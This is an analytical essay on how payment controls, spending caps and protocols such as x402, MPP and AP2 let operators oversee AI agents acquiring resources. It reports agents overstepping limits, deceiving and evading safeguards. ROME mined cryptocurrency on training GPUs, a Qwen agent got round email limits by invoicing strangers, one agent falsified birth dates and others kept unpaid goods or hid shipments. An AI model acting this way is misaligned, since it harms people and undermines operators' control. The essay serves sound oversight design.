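# Payment friction as a check on AI agents acquiring resources

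## How software agents pay for things, and what payment friction is

An AI agent is software that carries out a task over many steps, with little supervision between steps. It can search the web, write and run programs, send messages and, increasingly, buy things. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for its spending. Payment friction is anything that makes a payment slower, more expensive or subject to a decision, such as a price, a limit, an identity check or an approval. Payment companies have mostly tried to remove it. Some of it may be worth keeping when the buyer is an agent, because a payment is one of the few points where an operator can see what the agent is about to obtain and stop the purchase.

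### What agents acquire, and why operators want to watch

Researchers do not agree on a definition of "agent". In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for four properties rather than offer a new definition. The system must work with minimal oversight, pursue a high-level objective (such as "make money") by breaking it into smaller ones, use tools to change things outside itself, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. The planning requirement is easy to meet, since it takes only three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, such as looking up a price, renting a machine and starting a job on it. They also use words like "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without making claims about intentions, and "buy" should be read the same way.

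Agents already spend money. Kaliski (2026), an engineer at the payments company Stripe, points to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex in the talk *Building safe Payment Infrastructure for the autonomous economy*. These agents run on subscriptions or on charges for each token, the small unit of text by which model companies bill. Beyond the model itself, an agent may need paywalled data, search services, accounts on other systems or more computing time. Resource acquisition means an agent gaining any of these, or money, that it did not have before. Most of it is innocent, and many tasks require it.

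The simplest reason to watch agents' spending is that agents make mistakes. In May 2026 an operator gave an agent full access to an account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers by the hour, and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyist network made up mostly of very small machines. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent rented five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, then repeatedly resubmitted its set-up template, which duplicated the whole set-up each time. A day later the charge was $6,531.30, which AWS eventually negotiated down to $1,894. People who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

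Outsiders can cause bad purchases too. Dark patterns are web designs that push visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how these designs steer web agents, found that 31% of human users fell for them. It rates the risk to agents as similar or greater, since nobody has equipped agents to resist. Cruder tricks also work, such as Kaliski's example of a copy of Amazon's shop at a different web address.

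The remaining reason comes from philosophy. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources among the proposed examples, and money and computing power fit well, since they help with almost anything. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that being useful for a goal doesn't make something likely to be pursued. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance, because people also care about fairness, the law and each other. This is a good objection to forecasts of catastrophe, which are Thorstad's target, but it weakens the case for oversight much less, because that case can rest on usefulness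 alone. Since money and computing power are so widely useful, a confused agent, a hijacked agent and an agent with bad goals can all do more harm once they have them, and an operator who watches purchases doesn't need to know in advance which kind of agent is buying.

### The person at the checkout

A person buying something online used to open an account with the seller, enter a card number, approve the purchase, and read the bill at the end of the month. Adebayo (2026), in *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?*, notes that most payment systems still assume a person is involved. Standing orders and subscriptions run without one, but they only repeat an earlier instruction, whereas an agent can choose the seller, the item and the time of purchase. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund,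 call this a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay".

When a software agent pays, the most obvious step to disappear is a person's click to approve the payment. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) identifies this as the main difficulty, because payment systems treated the person's presence as grounds for trust, and without it they need another way to establish who is paying and why. The step of opening an account can also disappear, since x402 and similar protocols let a program pay a seller as part of an ordinary web request, without anyone having registered with that seller.

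An agent's spending still produces a bill, but the bill often arrives too late or goes unread. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reports that Amazon ran up a $1.8 million bill on a failed coding project using the AI model Claude, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. In the DN42 case, the operator noticed within a day, but only because the charge reached the card. AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, and its budget alerts use the same delayed data.

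*Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, states that whoever deploys an agent remains legally responsible for what it does. Operators therefore remain liable even as they lose the points at which they used to review payments. Munday also suggests that payments will become faster, more numerous and smaller, which would make review even harder. It is unclear how far any of this has gone. Davidovic and Tourpe call adoption early and limited, and when an audience member asked Kaliski how many payments agents had made, there were no public figures to give.

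### A research agent with $600 a month

The example used throughout is an invented research agent that has $600 a month to spend and works unattended, including nights and weekends. It buys data at $0.01 per call (one request from a program to a service) and rents graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, at $3 an hour each.

The $600 buys 60,000 calls, 200 processor-hours, or a mix of the two. At one call a second, the money lasts 16 hours and 40 minutes. Eight processors running together cost $24 an hour and use it up in 25 hours. An operator relying on day-old billing data could miss a problem until nearly the whole month's budget was gone.

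### Price, technical cost and human attention

People in the payments business tend to talk about friction as one thing. It is at least three, and they behave differently.

One is the price itself, the cent for a call or the $3 for an hour. A budget can limit an agent's use of a resource only if the resource has a price. But a price does not ensure that anyone judges the purchase. An agent with money in its account can pay for a useless dataset as easily as for a useful one, and whether it considers the cost at all depends on its training and instructions. Every server in the DN42 case had a price, but this did not slow the agent down.

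Another kind of friction is technical, and includes the processor's fee, the waiting, and the work of connecting to the seller. If a card payment carried a fixed fee of 30 cents, for example, paying separately for 60,000 calls would cost $18,000 in fees for $600 worth of data. Alchemy's *What are agent payments?* also says that ordinary fees make tiny purchases uneconomical. Alchemy sells tools for agent payments and has an interest in the point, but the arithmetic supports it. High fees also unintentionally pushed sellers towards subscriptions and bulk purchases, which somebody had to decide to sign up for.

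This unintended check on agents is weakening. Adebayo reports that in June 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, a service intended for payments as small as fractions of a cent. Kaliski's talk included a live one-cent payment for a single web request, made in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one unit of a currency, usually the dollar.

The third kind is human attention, the time and thought a person gives to a purchase. Writers on micropayments call the effort of deciding whether something is worth its price a "mental transaction cost". If the research agent's operator spent ten seconds on each of 60,000 calls, the job would take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. *AESP* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents' payments within limits that people set, observes that having a human approve every call defeats the purpose of delegating. That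 is plainly true for the data, but much less so for the processors. If the agent rents them in blocks of ten processor-hours, spending the same $600 takes 20 approvals, which at ten seconds each take the operator under four minutes. The attention required depends on the number of decisions and hardly at all on the number of dollars.

An operator can also decide in advance how much an agent may spend by setting a spending cap, a limit that something outside the agent enforces. The operator decides once, and the cap then blocks payments that would exceed it. A person can still review cheap payments individually, as Kaliski did when he explicitly approved the one-cent payment before it went through. Engineers can remove the technical friction from a payment and still leave the decision to a person.

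### Funding, authorisation, settlement and dispute

A payment has four stages, and an operator's power over it changes from one to the next.

Funding gives the agent access to money. The operator might deposit prepaid credit, attach a card or open an account on which the seller extends credit. This choice largely determines the operator's exposure, which is the most the agent can spend before the controls stop it. If the research agent draws on a $600 deposit and the seller stops serving it when the deposit runs out, the exposure is $600. If it draws on a company card with a $10,000 limit, it can exceed its monthly budget unless something enforces that budget.

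Authorisation is the decision to let a particular payment proceed. Kaliski demonstrated it with a payment token limited to $25, thirty days and one seller. Stripe refused the payment when the seller asked for $50, but it succeeded when the seller asked for less. Davidovic and Tourpe want fixed rules at this stage because language models can give different outputs for the same input, which would make the check unreliable. They also point out a legal problem, which is that most payment regimes require a payment order to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder. An agent may instead act under a general mandate, a signed record of what its user has authorised, with no instruction for the individual purchase.

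Authorisation can also fail when every payment follows the rules. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, describes how repeating, splitting or timing payments can break the intended limits, because the rules check each payment separately. A rule that allowed the research agent up to $1 per payment would not stop it from buying the same worthless record 60,000 times.

Settlement moves the money to the seller. In the United States, ordinary bank transfers through the ACH network typically take one to two business days and remain reversible for a period, according to Catena, a company that works on finance for agents. Newer systems such as FedNow settle payments immediately or almost immediately, and these payments are designed to be final. Faster settlement is useful to an agent in the middle of a task, but it gives the operator less time to reconsider the payment.

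In a dispute, the payer tries to get the money back. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' liability for unauthorised payments, but the Consumer Bankers Association warns that the limit may not apply to payments made by agents. A consumer who hands a card to another person may be liable for payments that person makes against the consumer's wishes, and an agent's mistakes could fall under the same exception. Even a successful dispute recovers only the money, after the agent has already copied the data and run the computation, so an operator who cares about what the agent acquires has to act at the funding or authorisation stage.

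### What counts as a control point

A control point is a step that an action must go through, where someone other than the agent can see the action and refuse it. That can be a person, or a company whose software applies a rule that the operator chose. Kaliski similarly argues that spending limits should not depend on a model remembering an instruction. Computer security has a much older version of the idea, which applies to the part of an operating system that decides which programs may open which files. That part must run every time, and no program may be able to bypass or alter it.

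Many familiar safeguards are not control points. An instruction telling the research agent to stay under $600 does not count, because a purchase can go ahead whether or not the agent follows it. A monthly bill does not count either, because it shows the operator what happened but gives no chance to refuse it. Stripe's token is a control point for the seller and the amount, but not for the item. In another of Kaliski's examples, an agent buys an orange T-shirt when its user wanted a purple one. The token would not prevent this, because Stripe cannot tell the two purchases apart when both are from the right shop at the right price.

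The DN42 case is a problem for governing agents through payments, because AWS provides the service first and charges for it later. The card issuer could perhaps have declined the $6,531.30, but the servers had already been running for a day. The rental did have to pass through AWS's own permission system, but nobody had configured that system to refuse large machines. InfoQ judges that controls which have existed for years would have stopped the agent at that point. The research agent's two suppliers could also differ in when they charge. Payment is a control point for data if the seller requires its cent before answering each call. But if the processor company sends an invoice at the end of the month, the agent has already used the computing time before anyone can refuse to pay.

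## Working out which ways of getting resources involve a payment

A payment control only affects what an agent pays for, even when the seller charges before delivering. An operator should therefore start by listing the ways the agent could get resources, and six are worth checking. The agent can buy things with the operator's money or with money it has earned. It can find a new use for resources the operator has already paid for. It can use someone else's credentials, meaning their account passwords and keys. It can sign up for free tiers, the limited free service that many sellers offer, and it can receive things from people.

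The three tests of a control point apply to each route: whether the agent must make a payment, whether someone else can see the payment, and whether they can refuse it in time.

Payment checks cover buying with the operator's money more easily than the other five routes. The agent has to pay before it gets the goods, unless the seller charges afterwards, as AWS did in the DN42 case. A card company, a bank or a seller of prepaid credit can decline the payment.

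### Resources the operator has already paid for

An agent can gain computing power without buying any by using machines it already has for another purpose. This happened during the development of ROME, an open-source model for software tasks from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. During these attempts, the agent could call tools and run code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the effects of a program.

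*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes the incident. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations in return for newly issued coins. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a faulty setting or an intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had initiated those steps. It had diverted graphics processors from training to mining. Its prompts contained no request for this, and its tasks didn't require it.

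The team interprets the behaviour as an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but its account doesn't establish why the agent started mining, how much it mined or who would have received the coins. The account is weak evidence that ROME was seeking money in any meaningful sense, though it is much better evidence about which controls work.

A payment control could not have stopped this, because no payment took place. A bill would not have done much to reveal it either. Suppose the research agent rents eight processors for $24 an hour and uses two of them to mine cryptocurrency. The seller's bill is the same as if all eight were doing research. The operator loses $6 of computing every hour and might notice only that the work is going slowly. In ROME's case, the team found out through a firewall that monitored the network, and they still needed detailed logs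 to work out that the agent was responsible.

Afterwards the team built practice tasks with hidden security traps and, for further training, prepared example runs that avoided them. This may well make the behaviour rarer, but it does not create a control point, because it still depends on what the agent does. For this route, an operator needs to limit what the rented machines may run and connect to, and to record which job used each processor.

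### Money the agent has earned

An agent that earns money still has to pay for what it buys, but its operator may no longer be the one who can refuse the payment. The most ambitious attempt to build such an agent is *Automaton*, open-source software from early 2026 by Conway Research. The company advertises it as the first AI that can "earn its own existence" without needing a human.

According to Conway Research, the software creates its own cryptocurrency wallet when it first runs, obtains a key for Conway's services and begins work on a starting instruction from its creator. It uses the most capable models when it has plenty of money. When funds run low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks. At a critical level it does as little as possible while looking for "any path to revenue", and it stops when its balance reaches zero. Conway Research also claims that the software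 can edit its own code, and that a successful copy can set up another copy and fund its wallet.

The servers come from Conway Cloud, a service from the same makers that also sells model access and registers domain names. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, says it accepts stablecoins without requiring an account or identity check. According to TBPN Digest (2026), the software's creator, Sigil Wen, presents this as what independent AI had been missing, because nobody has to co-sign each purchase.

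One user who ran Automaton for 14 days reported in the project's public issue list that it had completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on running the model and earned nothing. Goals such as "Create live proposal batch #265" suggest that it was mostly producing sales proposals that led to no sales. A single run doesn't show that Automaton can never cover its costs. But in this run it was spending its operator's money, as an ordinary agent does, and the operator could have stopped it by not adding more.

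Automaton is an odd case because its makers themselves rely on payment friction. It is supposed to stop when it runs out of money, but how firm that stop is depends on who enforces it. The software's check on its own balance is part of a program that can edit its own code, although Conway Research states that certain protected files are off limits. A seller that refuses to run a server without payment is much harder to get around. The makers have also written a "constitution" that forbids fraud and spam and tells the software to accept shutdown rather than do harm, but these instructions are not a control point.

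Whenever an agent earns money, who can refuse the purchases it makes with that money depends on where customers' payments go. If they go into an account that the operator controls, the operator or its bank can still see and refuse purchases. If they go into a wallet that only the agent controls, only the seller can refuse, because no bank handles the agent's payment.

Even an account in the operator's name can let an agent spend more than its allowance. Suppose the research agent sells summaries of its data for $400, and the money goes into the same prepaid account as its $600 allowance. The agent can now spend $1,000 that month. A limit on total spending would have held it to $600, but if the balance is the only limit, that limit rises with every sale. The simplest fix is to send the agent's income to an account it cannot spend from.

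### Whether agents can earn more than they cost

In simulations, agents make money quite reliably. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. Over one simulated year, the model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. The run ends early if the model misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, and the best score had been rising by roughly $822 a month.

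These balances leave out the cost of running the model. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, which would cost $1,200 to $2,000 at an assumed price of $20 per million, and the text the model reads costs extra. The best models might still make a profit, but a smaller one than their scores indicate.

It's also hard to know what a simulated profit means. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, and *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model recognised the test and recalled the paper describing it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up, haggled weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

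With real money and real customers, the results are worse. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes 15 online businesses that Andon Labs started on November 30, 2026, five each for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and a browser. The agents chose their own business ideas and could not send unsolicited messages to find customers. After 77 hours they had made 12 sales worth $825.91 in total and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of computing.

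Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that all 15 lost money, between $18 and $503 each. Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent so little, but it sold nothing. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, including funeral programmes and energy reports for building permits, but its advertising costs pushed its average loss to $203. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. Fable came 12th in the simulation but was the only model that could sell steadily to real people, which is a reason to be careful with either ranking.

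An earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven agents $300 each, a computer, an email address and the instruction to make as much money as they could. After 72 hours, their combined balance had fallen from $2,100 to $1,740.20. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. They also used about $2,800 worth of inference, nearly eight times what they spent on everything else. An operator who capped only the agents' bank accounts, and not the account that pays for the model, would have left most of the spending uncapped.

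Bottleneck Labs' previous attempt, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, put one agent in charge of an existing phone app for 24 hours. The agent brought in no new revenue and lost $447 by the company's count, although the money in the accounts fell by only $99.50.

A longer trial in a physical business went no better at first. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave an agent $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm from mid-April. By mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending went on setting up the café, and some on 3,000 rubber gloves. Samiopenlife, a blog in the voice of an AI agent, reports about $2,370 spent and $50 earned in its first 79 days. The blog is weak evidence, but it plausibly reports that publishing platforms banned or suspended the accounts the agent was using to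 find work.

None of these real-money trials produced an agent that covered its own costs. But the trials were short, and a new shop run by a person would probably also lose money in its first few days. Andon Labs concludes that models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. That seems fair, and it means operators should decide where an agent's income will go before it earns any. For now, an agent nearly always spends someone else's money, so the person who funds it can usually still stop the funding.

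### Credentials, free tiers and gifts

When an agent uses someone else's credentials, there is often a payment, but the owner of the credentials makes it instead of the operator. Suppose the research agent uses a colleague's key to the data service, which it found in a shared folder. The key is valid, so the seller charges the colleague's account. The agent's own $600 stays untouched, and the operator may even think the agent is being thrifty. The operator's spending limit can't stop these charges, though the colleague's might. The same is true of a stolen key, where protection depends on how narrowly the owner limited the key and how quickly the owner can cancel it.

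Free tiers involve no payment, so the operator's payment controls don't apply to them. The seller decides who can sign up and how much each account gets. If the data seller in the running example gave every new account 1,000 free calls, an agent that opened 60 accounts would have 60,000 calls, as many as its whole monthly budget could buy.

A sign-up form is a weak barrier against this if it depends on honest answers. Faisal reports that in Andon Labs' real-money trial, Neon twice entered invented birth dates on such forms. Fable refused to do so, calling it "a false statement about identity", and Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses. Whether the forms stopped an agent therefore depended on the model. An identity check that the seller verifies itself would be a stronger barrier. RepliBench, which tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself,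 covers checks of this kind.

Gifts are the least visible route, because the operator may never hear about them. People can give an agent data, access, labour or publicity, and the giver can see the request and refuse it. One agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial got a software developer to recommend its product publicly in return for a free review of the developer's code. The trade was apparently welcome, but it involved no money, so no spending limit could have applied.

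Sellers can also give things away by mistake. In a separate round of vending-machine simulations, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and that Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Both models had money and a normal way to pay. Payment controls can block a payment but can't force an agent to make one.

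### Agents that would not have paid

ROME never tried to buy anything, which leads to the main objection to governing agents through payments. A spending cap restricts only agents that would have paid for resources. It doesn't stop an agent that takes a key or misuses machines it already has, and people worry most about those agents.

The objection is right about those agents, but most agents in use pay for resources, and their mistakes are expensive enough to be worth limiting. Most of the recorded losses are mundane, such as five oversized servers, a failed coding project that nobody checked on for months, and a large number of rubber gloves. In each case an agent used an account that its operator had given it, and a limit at the point of purchase would have reduced the damage. In the real-money trial, no business could lose more than the $1,000 in its account unless someone gave it credit.

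This reply is weaker for agents in training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that nobody asked for, and the developers may not yet know how the agent behaves. A company that trains agents on its own processors should rely much less on payment controls than a company that rents a finished agent to buy data.

Payment records can also help a little in detecting agents that get resources without paying. If every legitimate resource has a matching payment, an operator can compare what the agent is using with what was paid for. If the operator paid for eight processors and the agent is using nine, the ninth needs an explanation. This comparison would not have caught ROME, which used machines the team had already provided, but it could reveal borrowed credentials or a collection of free accounts if the operator checks the agent's activity as well as its bills.

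### What happens when the money runs out

The control might also cause some of the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. An agent that uses up its budget before finishing its task has a new reason to look for resources elsewhere.

The nearest evidence, from Bottleneck Labs, concerns blocked email rather than a spent budget. An agent running on the model Qwen 3.8 was offering paid reviews of software projects by email. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription to a second provider and sent 113 more messages before that provider blocked it too. It then switched to Stripe invoices, because Stripe emails them directly to customers. In its reasoning, the agent called this "a delivery mechanism I fully control". It sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each, to strangers who had ordered nothing. A second agent, running on Grok 4.5, also used invoices to get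 around its email limit, sending $81 worth. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

Each provider's limit stopped the emails. The agents then used a permitted tool for a purpose nobody had planned for, and the result changed from unwanted advertising to bills totalling $12,431. A spent budget could plausibly have a similar effect, though this trial didn't test that.

Other agents reacted to difficulty differently. Almost all the agents in the same trial chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Astra, in Andon Labs' trial, filed 21 requests for human help. How agents respond when stuck seems to vary a lot between models, and probably with instructions too. Agents in both trials were told to make money, an instruction few operators would give a research agent. Automaton's design looks unwise from this angle, since it makes the search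 for revenue broadest when the balance is nearly gone.

An operator can reduce the risk by deciding in advance what an agent should do when its budget runs out. The research agent, for example, could have instructions to save its work, report what it still needs and wait. It might not follow them, so the operator should also check for ways it could get resources without paying before tightening the budget. A low cap on data purchases does little good if the agent can use a colleague's unlimited key stored in the same folder.

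### The research agent's routes

The table applies the three tests to the research agent. It splits purchases with the operator's money into two rows, according to when the seller charges.

| Route | What the agent might do | Must it pay first? | Who can see it | Who can refuse in time | Does the $600 limit cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's money, charged first | Buy data at $0.01 a call | Yes | Operator and data seller | Data seller or payment company | Yes |
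| Operator's money, billed later | Rent processors at $3 an hour | No | Processor company at once, operator later | Processor company, if the operator has set limits there | Only if those limits match it |
| Money it earned | Spend $400 from selling summaries | Yes | Whoever holds the account, and the seller | Operator, if it controls the account; otherwise only the seller | Only if it limits total spending |
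| Resources already paid for | Mine cryptocurrency on rented processors | No | Anyone monitoring the machines | Whoever controls what the machines may run | No |
| Someone else's credentials | Use a colleague's key to the data service | Yes, with the colleague's money | Colleague and data seller | Colleague or data seller | No |
| Free tiers | Open 60 accounts with 1,000 free calls each | No | Data seller | Data seller | No |
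| Gifts | Ask a university laboratory for its dataset | No | The laboratory | The laboratory | No |

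## Choosing a payment method: who can refuse, freeze or reverse a payment

When an agent buys something with its operator's money, the payment method determines who else can intervene. Someone may be able to refuse the payment before the money moves, freeze the agent's funds so that nobody can spend them, or reverse the payment after the seller has the money. Bank customers are used to having all three protections, but some methods now offered to agents lack at least one.

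### A prepaid account with the seller

The simplest method is a prepaid account with each seller. The research agent's operator signs up with the data company, deposits $100 by card or bank transfer and receives a key, which the agent sends with every request. The seller checks the key, deducts a cent from the balance and returns the data. When the balance reaches zero, the seller stops returning data unless the operator has turned on automatic top-ups. These charge a card whenever the balance runs low, which removes most of the protection a prepaid balance provides.

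Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* lists opening an account, adding a payment method and obtaining a key as the traditional steps before an agent can pay for a service. These steps help an operator who wants control, because a person usually carries them out and so decides which seller the agent may use.

Once the operator has bought prepaid credit, the seller has most of the power. It can refuse any call, suspend the account or refund a charge. Whether it returns unspent credit depends on its terms. The operator's bank sees one payment of $100 and none of the 10,000 calls that follow, so it can't refuse a call, and a dispute with the bank would be about the deposit. The only record of what the agent bought is the seller's usage log. That log can be very detailed, but an operator with ten suppliers has ten logs and ten balances to check.

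### A virtual card for the agent

A virtual card is a card number that a bank or payments company, called the issuer, provides for a particular use without a plastic card. The operator could give the research agent one that works only at the processor company and only up to a monthly limit. When the agent enters the number, the seller's payment company sends the amount and the seller's details through the card network to the issuer, which approves or declines the payment within seconds. The seller usually receives the money a day or more later.

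The card issuer can refuse a purchase before the seller hands anything over, and can apply rules that the operator chose. The operator can also freeze the card at any time, which blocks new purchases but generally not those the issuer has already approved. Card networks have a formal procedure for disputing payments. The issuer knows who the operator is, and its statement shows the seller, the date and the amount, though rarely the item.

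Cards are a poor fit for one-cent purchases because of their fees, but they work better for renting processors in blocks or topping up a prepaid account. An agent that can read the card number can type it into any website, including a fake one, so the protection comes from the issuer's rules rather than from keeping the number secret.

### Paying one cent through x402

x402 takes its name from a status code in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate. Code 402 means "Payment Required". It sat almost unused for decades until Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, released x402 in May 2025. The protocol lets a seller quote a price in reply to a request and lets a program pay by repeating the request with a signed payment attached.

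Suppose the research agent wants one record from a seller it has never used. It sends an ordinary web request, without an account or a key, and the server replies with code 402 and the payment terms. *x402 Specification v2* gives an example in which the price is also one cent. The reply describes the product as "Access to premium market data" and lists the amount, the token, the blockchain, the seller's address and a time limit of 60 seconds. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and an address works roughly like an account number on it.

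The example is a one-cent purchase paid in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle. The amount appears as 10000 because USDC divides into millionths. Circle explains to developers that 10000 units make $0.01.

The agent's wallet, the software that holds the secret key to its address, then signs a transfer authorisation. This is permission for a single transfer, and it has six fields:

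| Field | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| from | The payer's address | An address starting 0x857b |
| to | The recipient's address | An address starting 0x2096 |
| value | The amount | 10000 units, or $0.01 |
| validAfter | When the permission starts | A time in seconds |
| validBefore | When the permission ends | 65 seconds after it starts |
| nonce | A random number that works only once | A 32-byte number |

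The signature covers all six fields, so changing the amount or the recipient would invalidate it. The project's own description, Coinbase's *x402*, makes it a principle that no form of payment the protocol supports may let the other parties move funds except as the client intended.

However, none of the six fields identifies the product. The web address of the data is in a separate, optional part of the message that the authorisation does not cover. The agent has signed a statement that this seller may take one cent from this wallet address during this minute, and the statement would be the same whatever the cent bought.

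The agent sends its request again with the authorisation attached. The seller usually passes it to a facilitator, a company that checks these payments and submits them to the blockchain. Before any money moves, the facilitator checks the signature, the payer's balance, the amount, the time window and whether the authorisation matches the seller's quote. It then simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.

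If the checks pass, the seller looks up the record and asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the authorisation to USDC's smart contract, the blockchain program that records who owns how much USDC. The contract moves the cent and marks the nonce as used. The facilitator pays the blockchain's fee, so the agent needs no currency other than USDC. The seller then returns the data and a receipt with the transaction number, the name of the blockchain and the payer's address.

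All this takes seconds, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent gets what it paid for. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a seller can collect the payment and then withhold the result, and that a seller who does the work before settlement risks not being paid. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) also reports security flaws, some of which let a buyer obtain a service without paying.

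### Who can say no to an x402 payment

The best place to refuse an x402 payment is the wallet, before it signs. A separate service that holds the key can apply a limit or ask a person to approve the payment, but if the agent holds the key, it approves its own payments and the wallet provides no check. The protocol allows either arrangement. *x402 Specification v2* puts the client's budget management outside its scope and leaves spending controls to whoever builds the software.

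Products that use x402 differ in whether a person must approve each payment. Base's *Make x402 Payments* describes a wallet tool for AI assistants in which the assistant sets a maximum price and a person then approves and signs every paid request. According to the guide, this currently suits larger purchases better. Cloudflare's software for building agents makes confirmation by a person optional. An operator who says only that its agents "pay with x402" therefore leaves open whether anyone approves the payments.

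A facilitator can also refuse a payment. Coinbase runs one that declines payments involving addresses that are under sanctions or carry a high risk of crime. But the seller chooses the facilitator, and Coinbase acknowledges that a seller can verify and settle payments without one. The screening also doesn't assess whether a purchase is sensible.

x402 has no way to reverse a payment at the network level after settlement, as CryptoSlate explains, so a refund is a new payment that the seller chooses to send. This hardly matters for a one-cent payment, but if the agent misreads a quote and pays $500, the operator depends on the goodwill of a seller whose name it may not know.

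### What the Machine Payments Protocol and AP2 add

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe wrote with the blockchain company Tempo Labs, keeps the exchange of request, price and payment but supports more payment methods. According to Cloudflare, an MPP seller can accept cards through Stripe, stablecoins, or bitcoin over Lightning, a network for small, fast bitcoin payments. MPP software can also buy from existing x402 sellers without changes.

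Permission to "use MPP" therefore does little to determine who can stop or reverse an agent's payments. If the agent buys data by card, the issuer can refuse the payment and the operator can dispute it. If it buys the same data with a stablecoin, there is no card issuer and no dispute procedure. The operator has to choose which payment methods the agent may use, as well as the protocol.

MPP also has sessions, meant for services that charge continuously or in very small amounts. The agent agrees once to pay, then makes payments of less than a cent with almost no delay. Sessions would suit the research agent's data purchases. With a session, the useful time to refuse is at the start, because nobody can sensibly review thousands of payments that each take less than a millisecond.

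Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025 with a large group of payment companies, deals with proof of what the user wanted. It works alongside cards, bank transfers and stablecoins rather than moving money itself, and an extension connects it to x402.

AP2's main tool is the mandate, a text with a cryptographic signature. If anyone alters the text, the signature no longer matches. AP2 launched with three types. A cart mandate lists the exact items and the price, and a user who is present signs it to approve the purchase. An intent mandate, for a user who will be away, sets conditions in advance, such as "market data from these two sellers, up to $50, before Friday". A payment mandate shows the card network and the issuer that an agent is involved and whether a person was present.

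In Kaliski's example of the orange T-shirt, a cart mandate would have recorded that the user wanted a purple one. A seller who compared the mandate with the order could refuse to sell the orange one. If nobody compared them, the user would still have good evidence in a dispute.

An intent mandate restricts an agent only as much as its wording does. If the operator of the research agent signs one for "useful datasets, up to $600", a purchase of 60,000 identical records can fall within that amount, and the seller has no reason to question whether they are useful. A mandate can also stop a purchase only if someone refuses to sell or pay without a matching one; otherwise it just records an instruction that the agent may have ignored.

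### The methods side by side

The table compares the three ways of moving money. An MPP payment has the properties of whichever method carries it, and AP2 can add a signed record to any of them.

| | Prepaid account | Virtual card | USDC through x402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse before payment | The seller, at each call | The issuer, using the operator's rules, or the seller | Whoever holds the wallet's key, the seller or its facilitator |
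| Who can freeze the funds | The seller | The operator or the issuer | Circle, or a wallet company that holds the key |
| Who can reverse a payment | The seller, by refunding it; the operator's bank may reverse the deposit | The issuer and card network after a dispute, or the seller by refunding it | Nobody, though the seller can send a new payment back |
| Who knows the payer | The seller | The issuer, and partly the seller | Perhaps only the company that supplied the wallet or sold the USDC |
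| What a person can read | The seller's log of calls | A statement with seller, date and amount | A public list of addresses, amounts and times; the product appears only in logs that the buyer or seller keeps |

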